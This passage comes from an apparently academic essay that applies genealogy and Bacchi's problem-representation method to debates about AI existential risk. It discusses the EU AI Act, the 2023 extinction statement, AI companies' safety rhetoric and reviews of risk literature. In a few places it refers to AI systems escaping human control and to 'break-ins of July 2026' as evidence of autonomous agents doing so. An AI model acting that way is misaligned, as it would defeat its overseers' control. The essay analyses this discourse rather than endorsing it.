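Later researchers have tried to remove Bostrom's values from the definition. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and leaves humanity to decide what that potential is through a long period of collective reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't identify threats to our potential before we know what it is. This objection is good when the supposed threat is slow technological progress, but weak when the threat is extinction, which would destroy our potential on almost anyone's understanding of it. Cremer and Kemp more or less accept this.

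In response to the kind of arithmetic Bostrom used, Brennan argues that people who fear AI generally expect it to arrive soon and think the risk is substantial, so they don't rely on one chance in a billion. Cremer and Kemp think this avoids the problem, because it gives no guidance about risks that really are tiny. Both points can be right. If AI might kill eight billion people this century, we have enough reason to prevent it without counting anyone in the far future.

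As a genealogy, *Democratising Risk* is rather short. Cremer and Kemp describe an "ideal type", a simplified model that individual authors only partly fit, and begin with its founder. They don't look for a tainted source or tell a story of progress, but they also don't trace how transhumanists and utilitarians came to work together or which other ways of studying extinction lost out.

### The debunking argument, premise by premise

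Some readers take histories like these as a reason to dismiss the warnings about AI. An argument that a belief lacks justification because of how people came to hold it is a debunking argument. Applied to AI, it runs like this:

1. People came to believe that AI poses an existential risk through a certain process, P.
2. P does not track the truth, so it would have led them to this belief even if the belief were false.
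3. They have no independent support for the belief.
4. Therefore the belief is unjustified.

The belief could still be true even if this conclusion is correct. A man who reads the time from a stopped clock has an unjustified belief, but it is true if he happens to look at the moment the clock shows.

A genealogist can supply the first premise from letters, grant records and dated texts, but the history has to be that of the people whose belief is in question. Suppose a student came to fear AI in a reading group that longtermists paid for. The group may explain the student's fear, but it doesn't explain how Turing came to fear AI in 1951, or why an engineer began to worry after the break-ins of July 2026.

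To test the second premise, we would need to know whether the reading group would have taught the same thing if the experiments had turned out differently, and historical records rarely show this. We could check whether its organizers ever dropped a claim after a failed prediction, or whether they assigned good papers by sceptics. Torres mentions that in the early 2000s Yudkowsky stopped assuming that the singularity would turn out wonderfully and began to fear that it might destroy humanity. His transhumanist background was the same before and after, so it didn't determine his opinion of the danger. Someone who wants to debunk his fear has to explain this change, although the change doesn't show that his reasons were good.

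Judging the third premise requires examining the arguments and experiments themselves, and a historian has no special skill at this. Support counts as independent if it would convince a competent person who had not been through P. For example, an AI safety institute might run an experiment because its donors were frightened, but if a sceptical laboratory repeats it and gets the same result, the donors' fear no longer matters much.

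Debunking arguments look more promising against values than against forecasts. A transhumanist can't point to an experiment showing that posthuman lives would be better than ours, and if they believe it only because their friends do, that is a reason for doubt. But philosophers disagree about what it would mean for any process to track moral truth. And if having a history were enough to undermine a value, we would also have to doubt that forced sterilization was wrong, because that conviction has a history too.

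### When origins matter

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim only by where it came from. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* accuses Torres of it, arguing that if eugenic origins were enough to make a movement eugenic, anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist too. Ronald Fisher may be a better example. Harper lists him among the eugenicists of the 1920s, but he also developed much of modern statistics, including the principle that experimenters should assign treatments at random. Doctors rightly still use randomized trials, because we can check that randomization works without considering Fisher's politics.

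The accusation is fair against anyone who argues that AI is safe because transhumanism began with eugenicists, but it is less fair to Gebru and Torres. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute Gebru founded, says that racism, ableism and other discriminatory attitudes "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI". This claim is about the present and, if true, would matter a good deal even if Huxley had never joined the society.

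The origin of a belief sometimes affects whether we should hold it, most clearly when the belief rests on testimony. If my only reason for believing that a model is safe is that its maker told me so, learning that the maker profits from the model should make me less confident.

These histories can also mislead readers through what they select, even if everything they report is true. If a website reported every test in which an AI model misbehaved and none in which it behaved well, a reader who counted the reports would overestimate how often models misbehave. Torres said that an early article in the TESCREAL series catalogued "some of the more egregious and shocking instances" of unacceptable views. Such a catalogue proves that some people in these movements held those views, but not how many. Finding out how many would require a random sample of members' writing and a comparison group, such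 as other academics. Moynihan had the opposite incentive because he worked with Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and his readers had to rely on Harper to learn about the eugenicists.

A critic can also use an idea's origins to decide where to look for mistakes. Gebru and Torres trace the movements' preoccupation with IQ to the early eugenicists, who ranked people by intelligence. That history gives a critic reason to check whether some arguments about superintelligence inherit the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity and that more of it always brings more power. If an argument depends on that assumption and the assumption is false, the argument fails regardless of where the assumption came from.

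### What genealogists claim instead

Foucault usually wanted to show that an arrangement people take for granted could have been otherwise. As Lorenzini quotes him, he hoped to find in that contingency "the possibility of no longer being, doing, or thinking what we are".

Pointing out contingency is a useful reply to people who present AGI as inevitable. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) analyses an essay in which Sam Altman describes AI as the result of thousands of years of discovery, from the moment people "figured out how to melt sand" for computer chips. This account leaves out the decisions of particular companies. Cremer and Kemp find a similar determinism in much writing on existential risk, where authors often treat stopping a technology as hopeless. They offer weather modification as a counterexample. The United States tried to extend the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt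 its enemy's supplies, and an international convention of 1976 seems to have curtailed further research.

On Lorenzini's account, the philosopher Colin Koopman thinks genealogists should do more than show that a concept is contingent. They should investigate what makes it possible to use the concept in practice and how it became a problem, so that people can experiment with alternatives. Cremer and Kemp come closest to this. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and journalists repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction. The mistake is easy to make because "existential catastrophe" covers both extinction and other losses of potential. Cremer and Kemp propose to study extinction risks and global catastrophes separately from the ethical questions of how bad extinction would be and what kind of society we should want, which a reader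 can accept without fearing AI any less.

Lorenzini wants more than this. He thinks most of Foucault's defenders have conceded too much to Habermas and the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who both asked why anyone should resist power. His answer relies on possibilizing genealogy, which records past resistance, such as the 1639 revolt in Normandy that took up half of Foucault's 1971–72 lecture course. Lorenzini argues that readers come to see themselves as part of a "we" that includes the rebels, and that this commits them to continue the struggle. A possibilizing genealogy of the race to build AGI might include the people who signed the 2023 pause letter.

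### From "could have been otherwise" to "should be changed"

Whether we can change something depends much more on how it works today than on how it began. An arrangement that could have been otherwise may still be impossible to change. The dodo might easily have survived if sailors had never landed on Mauritius, but nobody can undo its extinction now. People can also change things that no human decision produced, as they did when they eradicated smallpox.

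Researchers can easily change the definition of existential risk by adopting a new one in their next paper. The spread of knowledge about how to train large AI models is harder to undo. That knowledge might never have spread so widely, but thousands of people now have it, and a history of how they got it won't make them forget. A government that wanted to stop them from training models would have to know who has the necessary chips and whether other governments would cooperate. The convention against weather warfare is somewhat encouraging, but AI earns companies a great deal of money, which modifying the monsoon never did.

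Being able to change a practice is not a reason to change it. Britain could switch to driving on the right, as Sweden did in 1967, but it shouldn't go to the trouble just because its present rule is a historical accident. We need some reason to think the alternative would be better.

Lorenzini's "we" is supposed to supply that reason. He considers the objection that neo-Nazis could write a possibilizing genealogy of the defeated Nazis. He replies that neo-Nazis assume a fixed group that excludes everyone else, whereas the "we" of a genealogy is always open to new members. This reply does exclude the neo-Nazis, but it relies on a moral judgment, that open groups are better than closed ones, which Lorenzini didn't learn from the history of any revolt.

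Openness also doesn't settle the argument about AI. A campaigner for a pause could write a genealogy of workers who resisted dangerous machines, and an accelerationist could write one of inventors who defied guilds and censors. Both writers could invite everyone to join them. Lorenzini admits that genealogy doesn't determine exactly what we should do, or which genealogy to write. A reader of both histories would learn that people had successfully stopped some technologies and defended others, but would still have to find out how dangerous AI is and what would be lost by pausing its development.

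## How policies define the problem they claim to solve

Two people may fear the same AI disaster but propose policies that imply different problems. A pause in AI development makes sense if companies are moving too fast, whereas better safety tests make sense if nobody knows what new systems can do. Foucault used the term "problematization" for the process by which something becomes a particular kind of problem. The Australian political scientist Carol Bacchi turned the idea into a method for reading policies.

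### A response to a real situation

*On Problematization* quotes an interview Foucault gave to Paul Rabinow shortly before Foucault's death in 1984, in which he described two stages of problematization. First, social, economic or political changes make a familiar activity uncertain or difficult. These difficulties can last a long time before anyone reflects on them. Then people turn them into a problem, which sets the terms for several solutions, even contradictory ones. In the nineteenth century, for instance, advocates of solitary confinement and advocates of prison workshops disagreed bitterly, but both were asking how a prison could reform a criminal.

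Foucault told the interviewer François Ewald that ancient Greek wives were forbidden to have sex outside marriage, yet philosophers wrote hardly anything about this rule. They reflected most on the problems raised by conduct that custom left to free men's own judgment. So a historian who looked only at what the Greeks prohibited would miss most of what worried their moralists.

In the same interview, Foucault said that problematization is neither the representation of an object that already existed nor "the creation by discourse of an object that doesn't exist". At Berkeley in 1983, he had said more explicitly that studying the problematization of madness or crime did not mean denying that they were real. He called a problematization an "answer" to a concrete, real situation, but added that nobody could infer from the situation which answer people would give.

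A historian of AI policy has to explain both why the release of ChatGPT in 2022 unsettled many people and why governments went on to discuss AI as a possible cause of extinction. The release didn't determine how governments would define the problem, since they could have discussed AI only as a matter of copyright or unemployment.

### Working backwards from a proposal

*Introducing the ‘What’s the Problem Represented to be?’ approach* (Bacchi, 2012) starts from the premise that what people propose to do about something reveals what they think needs to change. If a government offers women training to help them win promotion, it implies that their lack of training holds them back. The analyst works backwards from the proposal to the problem it implies, which Bacchi calls a problem representation, and then questions that representation.

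Bacchi first called her method "What's the Problem?", but some readers thought she wanted them to find the real problem and solve it. She changed the name to "What's the Problem Represented to be?", or WPR. In shortened form, the seven steps are:

1. What is the problem represented to be in a particular policy or proposal?
2. What assumptions underlie this representation?
3. How did it come about?
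4. What does it leave unquestioned, and could people think about the problem differently?
5. What effects does it have?
6. How and where have people produced, spread and defended it, and how could they challenge or replace it?
7. Apply these questions to your own proposals.

Bacchi traces the thinking behind WPR to her 1990s research on affirmative action in six countries. In *WPR a short history* (Bacchi, 2025), she recalls that when people described affirmative action as special treatment for the needy, those in positions of privilege went unnoticed. WPR's question about effects covers limits on what people can say, changes in how they see themselves and others, and material consequences for their lives. In *Stop the Press! “Engaging” with generative AI*, Bacchi says researchers often skipped the last step of WPR when it had no number, so she and her colleague Susan Goodwin made it "Step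 7" in 2016.

One objection to the premise that proposals reveal what people think is that people may propose only what is possible. A doctor on a mountain may give painkillers for a broken leg because there is nothing else in the bag, not because the doctor thinks pain is the whole problem. Governments also propose what they can afford or get through parliament. Bacchi reasonably answers in *“Problem representations” Part II* that the aim is to reflect on how governing takes place, not on people's different opinions of a problem. If a government pays only for training, officials will count how many women were trained, and women who still don't get promoted may blame themselves, whatever the minister privately believed.

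This makes the method harder than the list suggests. Rönnblom and Edwards, who have taught and reviewed such work, report in *A critical explanation of uses of Carol Bacchi’s WPR approach* (2025) that people who claim to use WPR often just look for the problems a policy document names. For example, a gender equality policy may mention men's privilege while all its measures aim to change women.

### What the European Union's risk tiers imply

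In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a law that sorts uses of AI by risk. Galan and Schmidt, in *Risky Applications*, describe three tiers. The Commission wanted to ban some practices, such as social scoring. It would require high-risk systems, such as some used in education or critical infrastructure, to be assessed for compliance with the law. Other systems would face no specific requirements, except for transparency in some cases.

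Pham and Davies (2024), in *What problems is the AI act solving?*, took these tiers as the proposed solution and worked backwards to the problem. Bacchi explains their procedure in a 2025 commentary. They gathered AI policy documents that the Commission and its High-Level Expert Group on AI published between April 2018 and April 2021, because these show how the Act came to seem sensible. They read the documents repeatedly and coded them in several rounds, returning to the WPR questions throughout.

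Pham and Davies identified two problem representations. In the first, Europe needs AI to be productive, so the danger is having too little of it. A 2020 white paper promised gains that would make European industry more competitive. In the second, some AI threatens the rights of European citizens. The two conflict, since a government that cared only about productivity would have little reason to ban anything, while one that saw only a threat wouldn't leave most systems almost unregulated. Pham and Davies argue that the risk tiers reconcile the two. The Commission could treat particular uses of AI as the threat and leave companies free to sell the rest.

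That seems right about what the tiers achieve, but it doesn't show why officials chose them. Galan and Schmidt see continuity between the Act and the EU's existing product safety rules, so officials may simply have extended a system they already knew.

Pham and Davies are especially interested in what these documents imply about Europe. The Commission repeatedly presented trustworthy, ethical "AI made in Europe" as a goal and a trademark, which portrays Europe as an exceptional power that protects values other places neglect. Pham and Davies ask who belongs to this Europe. It is unclear whether the documents' promise to protect citizens covers migrants, or people elsewhere whom European AI affects. They also think the documents treat citizens mainly as participants in markets.

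They acknowledge that their account is incomplete because they studied only European policy documents, leaving out companies, the media, national governments and campaign groups. The documents can show how the Commission described Europe, but not whether Europeans came to see themselves that way. Bacchi praised them for examining their own position, which she says researchers often fail to do, and recommended the study as a model for using WPR.

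Bacchi also suggested that an analyst could work backwards from each passage Pham and Davies quote from the white paper, since these passages are themselves proposals. This makes the method more flexible but also harder to check, because someone who treats enough sentences as proposals can find many problems. In a master's thesis, *The Making of Trustworthy and Competitive Artificial Intelligence*, Kallioinen (2022) combined WPR with another method to study five Commission documents from the same years, and found that the Commission represented AI through eight perspectives, including education and ecology. Kallioinen was sorting themes and Pham and Davies were explaining the risk tiers, so their findings don't contradict each other, but neither study's count is a measurement. It would help if two teams worked backwards from the same documents separately and then compared their results.

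The problem also looks different if we work backwards from the EU Act's duties instead of its tiers. Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025) argues that the Act's strongest duties are the ones an auditor can check, such as keeping technical documentation and registering a system in a database. Judging by these duties, the problem looks more like badly documented AI than violated rights. Smuha (2025) is also sceptical that the Act will protect people effectively, because many of its key provisions leave regulatory tasks to the companies that provide the AI.

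### Seven questions for the extinction statement

Neither of the problems Pham and Davies found is about AI escaping human control. The Center for AI Safety made that danger famous in 2023 with a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority. A WPR analyst would, at least at first, set aside whether the risk is real and ask what kind of problem would make this proposal a solution.

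The 2023 statement's solution is to give the danger a higher priority, which implies that the problem is the low priority the world gives it now. Two months earlier, the signers of the pause letter had asked developers to stop building AI, and so made the building itself part of the problem. The 2023 statement included no such request. The heads of AI companies could sign it partly because it didn't commit them to changing anything they were doing.

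The wording depends on several assumptions. Speaking of mitigating a risk assumes that people can reduce it, and leaves open whether AI development should continue in the meantime. The phrase "from AI" presents the technology as the source of the danger, much as a virus is the source of a disease, although particular companies decide what to build. And a "global priority" requires somebody who can set priorities for the world, or at least governments that can agree on them.

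History partly explains how the representation came about. Governments first made policy about human extinction because of nuclear weapons, as Moynihan found, so nuclear war was an obvious comparison. But we would need the organizers' drafts and letters to learn why they chose these exact words.

The signers ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which made some policies much easier to propose. Governments already accept responsibility for both dangers and have treaties, inspectors, laboratory safety rules and stockpiles to deal with them. An official can therefore suggest tracking AI chips the way inspectors track enriched uranium without sounding eccentric. The comparison also makes it seem reasonable to act before a disaster has shown how much harm AI could do, as people already expect governments to do with nuclear war.

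But natural pandemics have no manufacturer and nuclear weapons belong to governments, whereas AI companies make and sell what their executives warn about. A comparison with asbestos would have led readers to think sooner about lawsuits, compensation and whether manufacturers should have to prove that their products are safe. The statement also leaves out climate change, although it is a worldwide danger and companies profit from its causes.

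We shouldn't make too much of these omissions, because a single sentence leaves out almost everything and the signers offered pandemics and nuclear war only as examples. An omission is better evidence when the speakers had room to raise the subject and still didn't. One could check whether executives who signed the statement discuss their companies' legal liability in their essays and their testimony to legislators.

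The statement's effects are also hard to establish. It may have encouraged people to see AI executives as guardians of humanity rather than manufacturers of a hazardous product. It may also have encouraged governments to set up AI safety institutes, as some did in 2023. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had alarmed officials too, so we can't tell from the dates how much the statement contributed.

Supporters spread and defended the 2023 statement's representation of the problem largely through the fame of its signers, and critics focused on present harms disputed it. The Center for AI Safety itself has since offered a different one in its November 2026 statement against Anthropic, which made a company's conduct the problem.

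The last step is to question the analyst's own proposal, here the comparison with asbestos. The comparison implies that the problem is a lack of liability. It depends on the assumption that victims can sue and courts can hear them, which would be false after an extinction. A company willing to risk everyone's death, including its owners', is also unlikely to be deterred by the threat of a lawsuit. Nuclear war is therefore the better comparison for extinction, though asbestos may be better for smaller disasters that people survive.

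### The demand to put present harms first

Suppose a critic answers the 2023 statement by demanding that governments address AI's present harms first. If we work backwards from this demand, the problem it implies is that future dangers are taking attention from harms such as biased hiring software. This assumes that attention is scarce, that one concern displaces the other, and that people can sort harms into present and future ones. The break-ins of July 2026 are hard to sort this way because they harmed other organizations and were also evidence about whether future systems might escape control.

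The demand to address AI's current harms first became prominent in 2023, when critics who had studied those harms for years replied to the pause letter. It leaves open when governments should turn to loss of control. Biased decisions won't end on a particular date, so a government that took "first" literally might never get to the second concern. The demand could do good by making legislators see rejected job applicants as people to whom they owe something. It could also make safety researchers look like a distraction, even when their work would help the same applicants. Critics have spread the demand through journals, conferences and the press, and anyone can challenge it by pointing to measures that address both concerns, such as outside access to companies' models.

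An analyst who prefers such measures should notice that this preference implies the problem is a lack of outside scrutiny. Defining the problem this way benefits people who want to provide that scrutiny.

### Whether there are only representations

In her commentary on Pham and Davies, Bacchi writes that there are no problems "per se", only problem representations. We can read this claim in a modest or a strong way.

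On the modest reading, people suffer from conditions whatever the government does, but people define a condition as a particular kind of problem when they propose a response to it. In *Troubling “problems”*, Bacchi gives the example of exercise programmes for children, which define childhood obesity as a problem of inactivity. A tax on sugary drinks would define the same condition as a problem of diet or of the food industry.

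On the strong reading, policy proposals create the trouble itself, which didn't exist before them. Some passages by Bacchi and her followers suggest this. She says she gradually moved from studying competing interpretations of problems to studying how policies produce problems as real. She quotes the sociologist Mitchell Dean's remark that there is "no such thing as risk in reality". Rönnblom and Edwards write that on this approach producing problems means producing reality, and that users who treat problems as existing "out there" have misunderstood it.

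The modest reading is much easier to defend. If exercise programmes make children more active but the children stay just as ill, the programmes have failed. We can say so only because the illness doesn't depend on how the programmes represent it. The strong reading would also undermine Bacchi's own criticism of policies. She objects that some problem representations hurt people, and that objection holds only if those people are hurt whether or not any policy recognizes it.

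Bacchi rejected the strong reading in 2012, when she wrote that her view "does not ignore the host of troubling conditions" in people's lives. She also rejected the idea that any one truth is as good as another. She says policies produce a problem of a particular sort, with consequences for how people live. Even Dean's remark has a sensible interpretation, because he goes on to say that risk is a way of making events calculable so that somebody can govern them. Officials invented the tiers of the AI Act, and a forecaster has to produce a figure like 10%, but whether an AI system escapes next year doesn't depend on those tiers or figures.

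Foucault's position is close to the modest reading and incompatible with the strong one. He said that problematizations respond to something real, but that the reality doesn't determine the response. Bacchi knowingly departs from him by disputing that existing difficulties provoke problematizations. She says that in WPR, earlier changes in social conditions do not drive problematizations. She worries that an analyst who starts from "difficulties" will adopt the government's categories without noticing. Her example is the sociologist David Garland, who used rising crime rates in his analysis without questioning what counts as a crime.

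The worry is fair, because crime rates depend partly on what legislators forbid and what the police record. But we should question the statistics while still taking the conditions into account. Turing had given a similar warning more than seventy years earlier, so we can't explain why proposals about extinction gained so much support in 2022 and 2023 if we ignore what was happening to AI systems then.

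Foucault and Bacchi also differ over how common problematizations are. Foucault looked for moments when people began to worry about something they had taken for granted, and he followed the results over centuries. Bacchi finds a problematization in every policy, and her latest book extends this to buildings and maps, according to Foucault News' *Carol Bacchi, What's the Problem Represented to Be?* (2026). Her version is more useful to someone who has to analyse a new bill quickly. But if every proposal contains a problematization, finding one in a statement about AI is unsurprising, and what it assumes and does is more interesting.

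### Whether one representation can be better than another

Rönnblom and Edwards say that WPR rules out any normative or political position, and admit this is hard to reconcile with their own feminism. But Bacchi, in *WPR and normativity*, says that analysts should assess representations by their "deleterious" effects, meaning harms that are often subtle or unexpected. She also says that WPR "takes the side of those who are harmed", which is surely a political position. She does, however, refuse to prescribe reforms. She and Goodwin argue that this refusal helps egalitarian politics, because reformers often rely on doubtful premises that somebody needs to question.

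So WPR can rank representations, but only with facts that the seven questions don't supply. Suppose we want to know whether it is better to represent AI as an extinction danger or as a source of present injustice. To take the side of those who are harmed, we would have to compare the people likely to be harmed when governments neglect each problem. If the chance of extinction is negligible, representing AI as an extinction danger may do harm by drawing money and attention away from people who need them now. If the chance is anywhere near 10%, neglecting it could be far worse for everyone, including the people whom biased software harms today.

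Even without agreeing on the probability of extinction, we can sometimes judge whether a policy serves its own stated aim. The EU said it wanted to protect fundamental rights, so if the AI Act's duties produce thorough documentation but little protection, the Act has failed by the EU's own standard. Judging this still requires evidence about what happens to people.

Bacchi has recently asked whether her kind of analysis is still politically useful. Her example is researchers who question whether diversity programmes work while opponents in the United States are trying to abolish them. AI safety rules could be vulnerable in the same way. An accelerationist could ask the first six questions about every proposed rule, find assumptions and silences in each, and never defend an alternative. But leaving AI unregulated is also a proposal. It implies that the problem is delay, and the accelerationist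 would have to say who is harmed if that is wrong.

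## What studies of AI risk discourse did and found

Since 2025, scholars have looked beyond government proposals to analyse manifestos, company web pages, executives' essays and academic papers, asking what these texts assume and whose authority they strengthen. Many share Foucault's interest in power, but few use his method.

### Three methods that people run together

Anthropic has written that regulation of AI should be "as surgical as possible". A Foucauldian analyst would ask how an AI company can say this and have officials treat it as expert advice. Part of the answer might be that only the companies can run certain tests and that governments invite them to consultations. The analyst would pay little attention to the word "surgical" and would not try to judge whether Anthropic is right.

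*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) sets out the linguist Norman Fairclough's version of critical discourse analysis, which has three stages. The analyst describes a text's vocabulary and grammar, interprets how its author produced it and how readers might understand it, and then explains it in terms of the power struggles around it. For example, an analyst might point out that calling a narrow law "surgical" makes a broader one sound clumsy. Fairclough was especially interested in naturalization, in which people repeat an assumption until it seems like common sense. The idea is close to the notion of ideology that Foucault distrusted.

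Critics of the method complain that researchers who use it let their politics determine their findings, follow no systematic procedure, and make claims about a text's effects without studying any readers.

The third method looks for sociotechnical imaginaries. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, defined these as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". They depict a society that science and technology could bring about and that would support further advances in turn. Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim first studied nations, including South Korea, which built a vision of national development around nuclear energy. An analyst of imaginaries would treat Anthropic's phrase as a small part of a larger vision, perhaps one in which private companies bring prosperity and governments mostly don't interfere.

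Each part of Jasanoff's definition requires its own evidence. A chief executive's essay is a public performance of a vision, but it can't show that anyone else shares the vision or that institutions have adopted it. *The Compulsory Imaginary* concedes this and describes the essays it analyses as attempts to establish an imaginary. Warnings of extinction fit the definition less well because extinction is not a desirable future, so the analyst has to work out what future those giving them would prefer.

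Scholars mix these methods. *The Compulsory Imaginary* uses critical discourse analysis to look for imaginaries, and other scholars use Siegfried Jäger and Florentine Maier's version of the method, which is based on Foucault. Mixing is reasonable as long as scholars don't treat a close reading of one essay as evidence of what a whole society believes.

### How three companies describe safety

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic tell the public about safety. They chose these companies because their chatbots are popular, and left out Microsoft because most of its documents were for business customers. They searched each company's website for the words "harm", "responsibility", "trust", "safety", "transparency", "accountability" and "mitigation". By July 2025 they had 75 documents: 38 updates, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research pages.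 Two of the researchers developed a set of codes on random samples, and one then coded all the documents, first for topics and later for features of the language such as metaphors.

The research found that the companies write a great deal about responsibility but little about accountability, which means having to explain and justify harm that has happened. The companies divide responsibility among themselves, governments and users, and they expect users to report problems and not to trust AI too much. They seldom say who will face consequences when something goes wrong. Google advises governments to be cautious about legal liability, arguing that the wrong rules might place unfair blame or stifle innovation.

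De and colleagues also found that the companies present themselves as the natural stewards of AI. OpenAI argues that it has to build the most advanced AI to deal with AI's effects on society. Google says that self-regulation and co-regulation work best in the "vast majority of instances", but adds that leaving the most far-reaching decisions to companies would be undemocratic. All three describe safety as work that never ends, which De and colleagues think gives them room for failure. But OpenAI is surely right that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and a company that denied it would be less trustworthy.

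The study can't show that AI companies are unusually vague about accountability, because it doesn't compare them with anyone else. An airline's safety page probably doesn't say who will pay after a crash either, since courts and contracts settle that. De and colleagues illustrate the patterns with quotations rather than counting how many documents contain them. They acknowledge that they didn't study readers, so they don't know how readers interpret the companies' favourite comparisons, with nuclear power stations and aircraft. They think these comparisons strengthen the companies' authority. But outside regulators can close a power station or ground a plane, so a reader might well conclude that AI needs such a regulator too.

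### Two readings of the same essays

In autumn 2024, Sam Altman published *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) and Dario Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* (about 10,000 words). Two scholars applied critical discourse analysis to both essays and came to rather different conclusions.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* finds the same four moves in each essay:

- The author distances himself from hype and then makes enormous predictions. Amodei says he dislikes it when AI leaders talk like prophets, and goes on to predict that AI may double the human lifespan.
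- He presents advanced AI as the next step in history. Altman sums up decades of research and investment in the words "deep learning worked".
- He mentions risks but doesn't let them change his optimistic conclusion.
- He makes his company seem indispensable without advertising it. Anthropic appears only twice in Amodei's essay.

Because the two companies compete and have different cultures, the study attributes the resemblance partly to the position they share.

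Pérez-Urbina studied 14 texts, including these two. He identified 19 executives and investors with the most power over AI, collected their longer writings since 2017, and kept two texts each from the seven who had written the most on the subject. He was looking for what he calls the techno-supremacy doctrine, an excessive trust in technology's ability to solve complex social problems. He coded individual sentences as supporting or opposing this doctrine, gave the stronger kinds of sentence double weight, and adjusted for length. From the weighted totals per 1,000 words, *P* for support and *A* for opposition, he calculated two scores:

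adherence = *P* − *A*

balance = min(*P*, *A*) / (*P* + *A*)

A text with *P* = 10 and *A* = 5 has an adherence of 5 and a balance of one third. Balance reaches its maximum of one half when support and opposition are equal.

Altman's essay had one of the highest adherence scores. Amodei's was one of two examples of what Pérez-Urbina calls "benign techno-optimism", which combines great hopes with serious doubts and non-technological remedies. Pérez-Urbina thus stresses how much the executives differ, unlike *The Compulsory Imaginary*, which emphasizes what two of them have in common.

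Both could be right, since two texts can have the same structure and recommend different things. *The Compulsory Imaginary* proposes a fair test of whether an author's caution is substantive, which is whether the doubts narrow the claims that follow. It concludes that Amodei's opening doubts about hype do not. But Amodei also lists five limits on how fast AI can bring progress, such as the need for data and the speed of the physical world. The study itself calls this "a real analytical effort", and these limits seem to narrow his claims at least somewhat.

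A better comparison would include optimistic essays about AI by people who have no AI company. Someone could remove the names and ask readers who don't know the essays to look for the four moves. If the moves were just as common in the outsiders' essays, they would be a feature of optimistic essays in general, and we would learn little from them about AI companies.

Pérez-Urbina's scoring also penalizes engineers. Acknowledging a risk counts as one point against the doctrine, but proposing a technical remedy counts as two points for it. An engineer who writes one sentence about a danger and another about a test that could detect it will therefore score as a believer in techno-supremacy. Pérez-Urbina also finds it suspicious that 13 of the 14 texts acknowledge risks and then manage, justify or resolve them, but most people who name a problem go on to say what to do about it. The remaining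 text, by the investor Marc Andreessen, acknowledges no concerns.

Five of the seven authors had a higher adherence score in their later text. The score for Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, moved from slightly against the doctrine in 2020 to strongly for it in 2025. But Pérez-Urbina warns that two texts can't show that someone changed their mind, because the occasion and audience may have differed. He doesn't report having a second coder check his coding, and he describes his paper as opposed to the doctrine.

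### Three manifestos and a charge of determinism

The studies of companies leave out people who warn about AI without building it, as well as critics of both groups. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) chose *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to represent those who warn; Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* to represent the accelerationists; and the research philosophy of DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, to represent the critics. For each text, they asked what future its authors want, who wins and loses in it, what part science plays, and whether people can still change course.

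The answers differ widely. MIRI wants humanity to survive and asks governments to agree on an "off switch" for AI development. Andreessen wants abundance, expects markets and entrepreneurs to supply it, and treats caution as an enemy. DAIR wants marginalized communities to help decide what researchers build and to be free to refuse it.

Oldenburg and Papyshev nevertheless conclude that all three texts are deterministic, because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. This is a strange kind of determinism, since the outcome depends on what people do. MIRI may be wrong about the danger, but it makes the same kind of claim as a doctor who says an infection will kill a patient unless she takes antibiotics. Even Andreessen must think regulators could stop progress, or he would have no reason to attack them. Oldenburg and Papyshev's own argument is also conditional, since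 they expect deterministic stories to keep narrowing policy unless governments take a more pragmatic approach.

One text is weak evidence about a whole group. DAIR's text is mainly about how to do research, so some of its differences from the other two may come from its purpose.

Oldenburg and Papyshev also find deterministic thinking in the AI policies of the European Union and five countries. They admit that it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers, but the range of countries suggests that the manifestos are not the source. By their account, Brazil's AI policy is mostly about economic growth and Russia's is about independence from Western technology, and either goal can make AI seem unavoidable without a theory of extinction. They summarize an earlier study by Bareis and Katzenbach (2022), which found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented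 AI as inevitable and disruptive. That study appeared before the extinction statement of 2023, so governments were already talking about AI this way without it.

### What 81 academic papers left out

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed academic papers on existential risk from AI. In September 2024 they searched two large scholarly databases and found 233 results. After removing 45 duplicates and discarding papers that only touched on the subject, they had 81. At least two of the three authors read each paper and asked how it defined AI, how it estimated time and probability, and what it said about the conditions dangerous AI would need.

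Many papers defined AI by comparing it with people, often through games or tests that pitted the two against each other. Some moved quickly from present AI to a future system with consciousness or a will of its own, without explaining how it would acquire them. Probability estimates were very common. One paper argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The reviewers suggest that such numbers give an impression of precision and turn an "author" into an "expert" on the future. Foucault would have recognized this point about the speaker's position, but it applies equally to an economist's inflation forecast, which may still be good.

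The most striking finding is that almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, companies and politics that AI depends on. The philosopher David Thorstad was an exception, arguing that limits on hardware and research would prevent runaway growth in intelligence.

Bareis and colleagues conclude that existential risks from AI are "wishful worries" rather than plausible dangers that policymakers must prioritize. The omissions they found in papers don't support such a strong conclusion. A paper that ignores the supply of chips has a gap in its argument, but filling that gap could give a reason to expect AI either to stop improving or to improve quickly. The reviewers also looked only at peer-reviewed work, which they assumed would be the most rigorous, so they missed the safety experiments that researchers only post online. And they criticize papers for portraying AI as an autonomous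 agent, but they searched for papers almost two years before the break-ins of July 2026, which made talk of autonomous agents much less speculative.

### Who examines whom

Every study that looked for claims of inevitability found them, but the claims differed in kind. Altman makes advanced AI sound like the natural outcome of history. MIRI says that such AI will lead to catastrophe unless someone stops it. DAIR expects technology to reproduce existing injustice until people change who controls it. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two, so treating them as versions of one belief is misleading.

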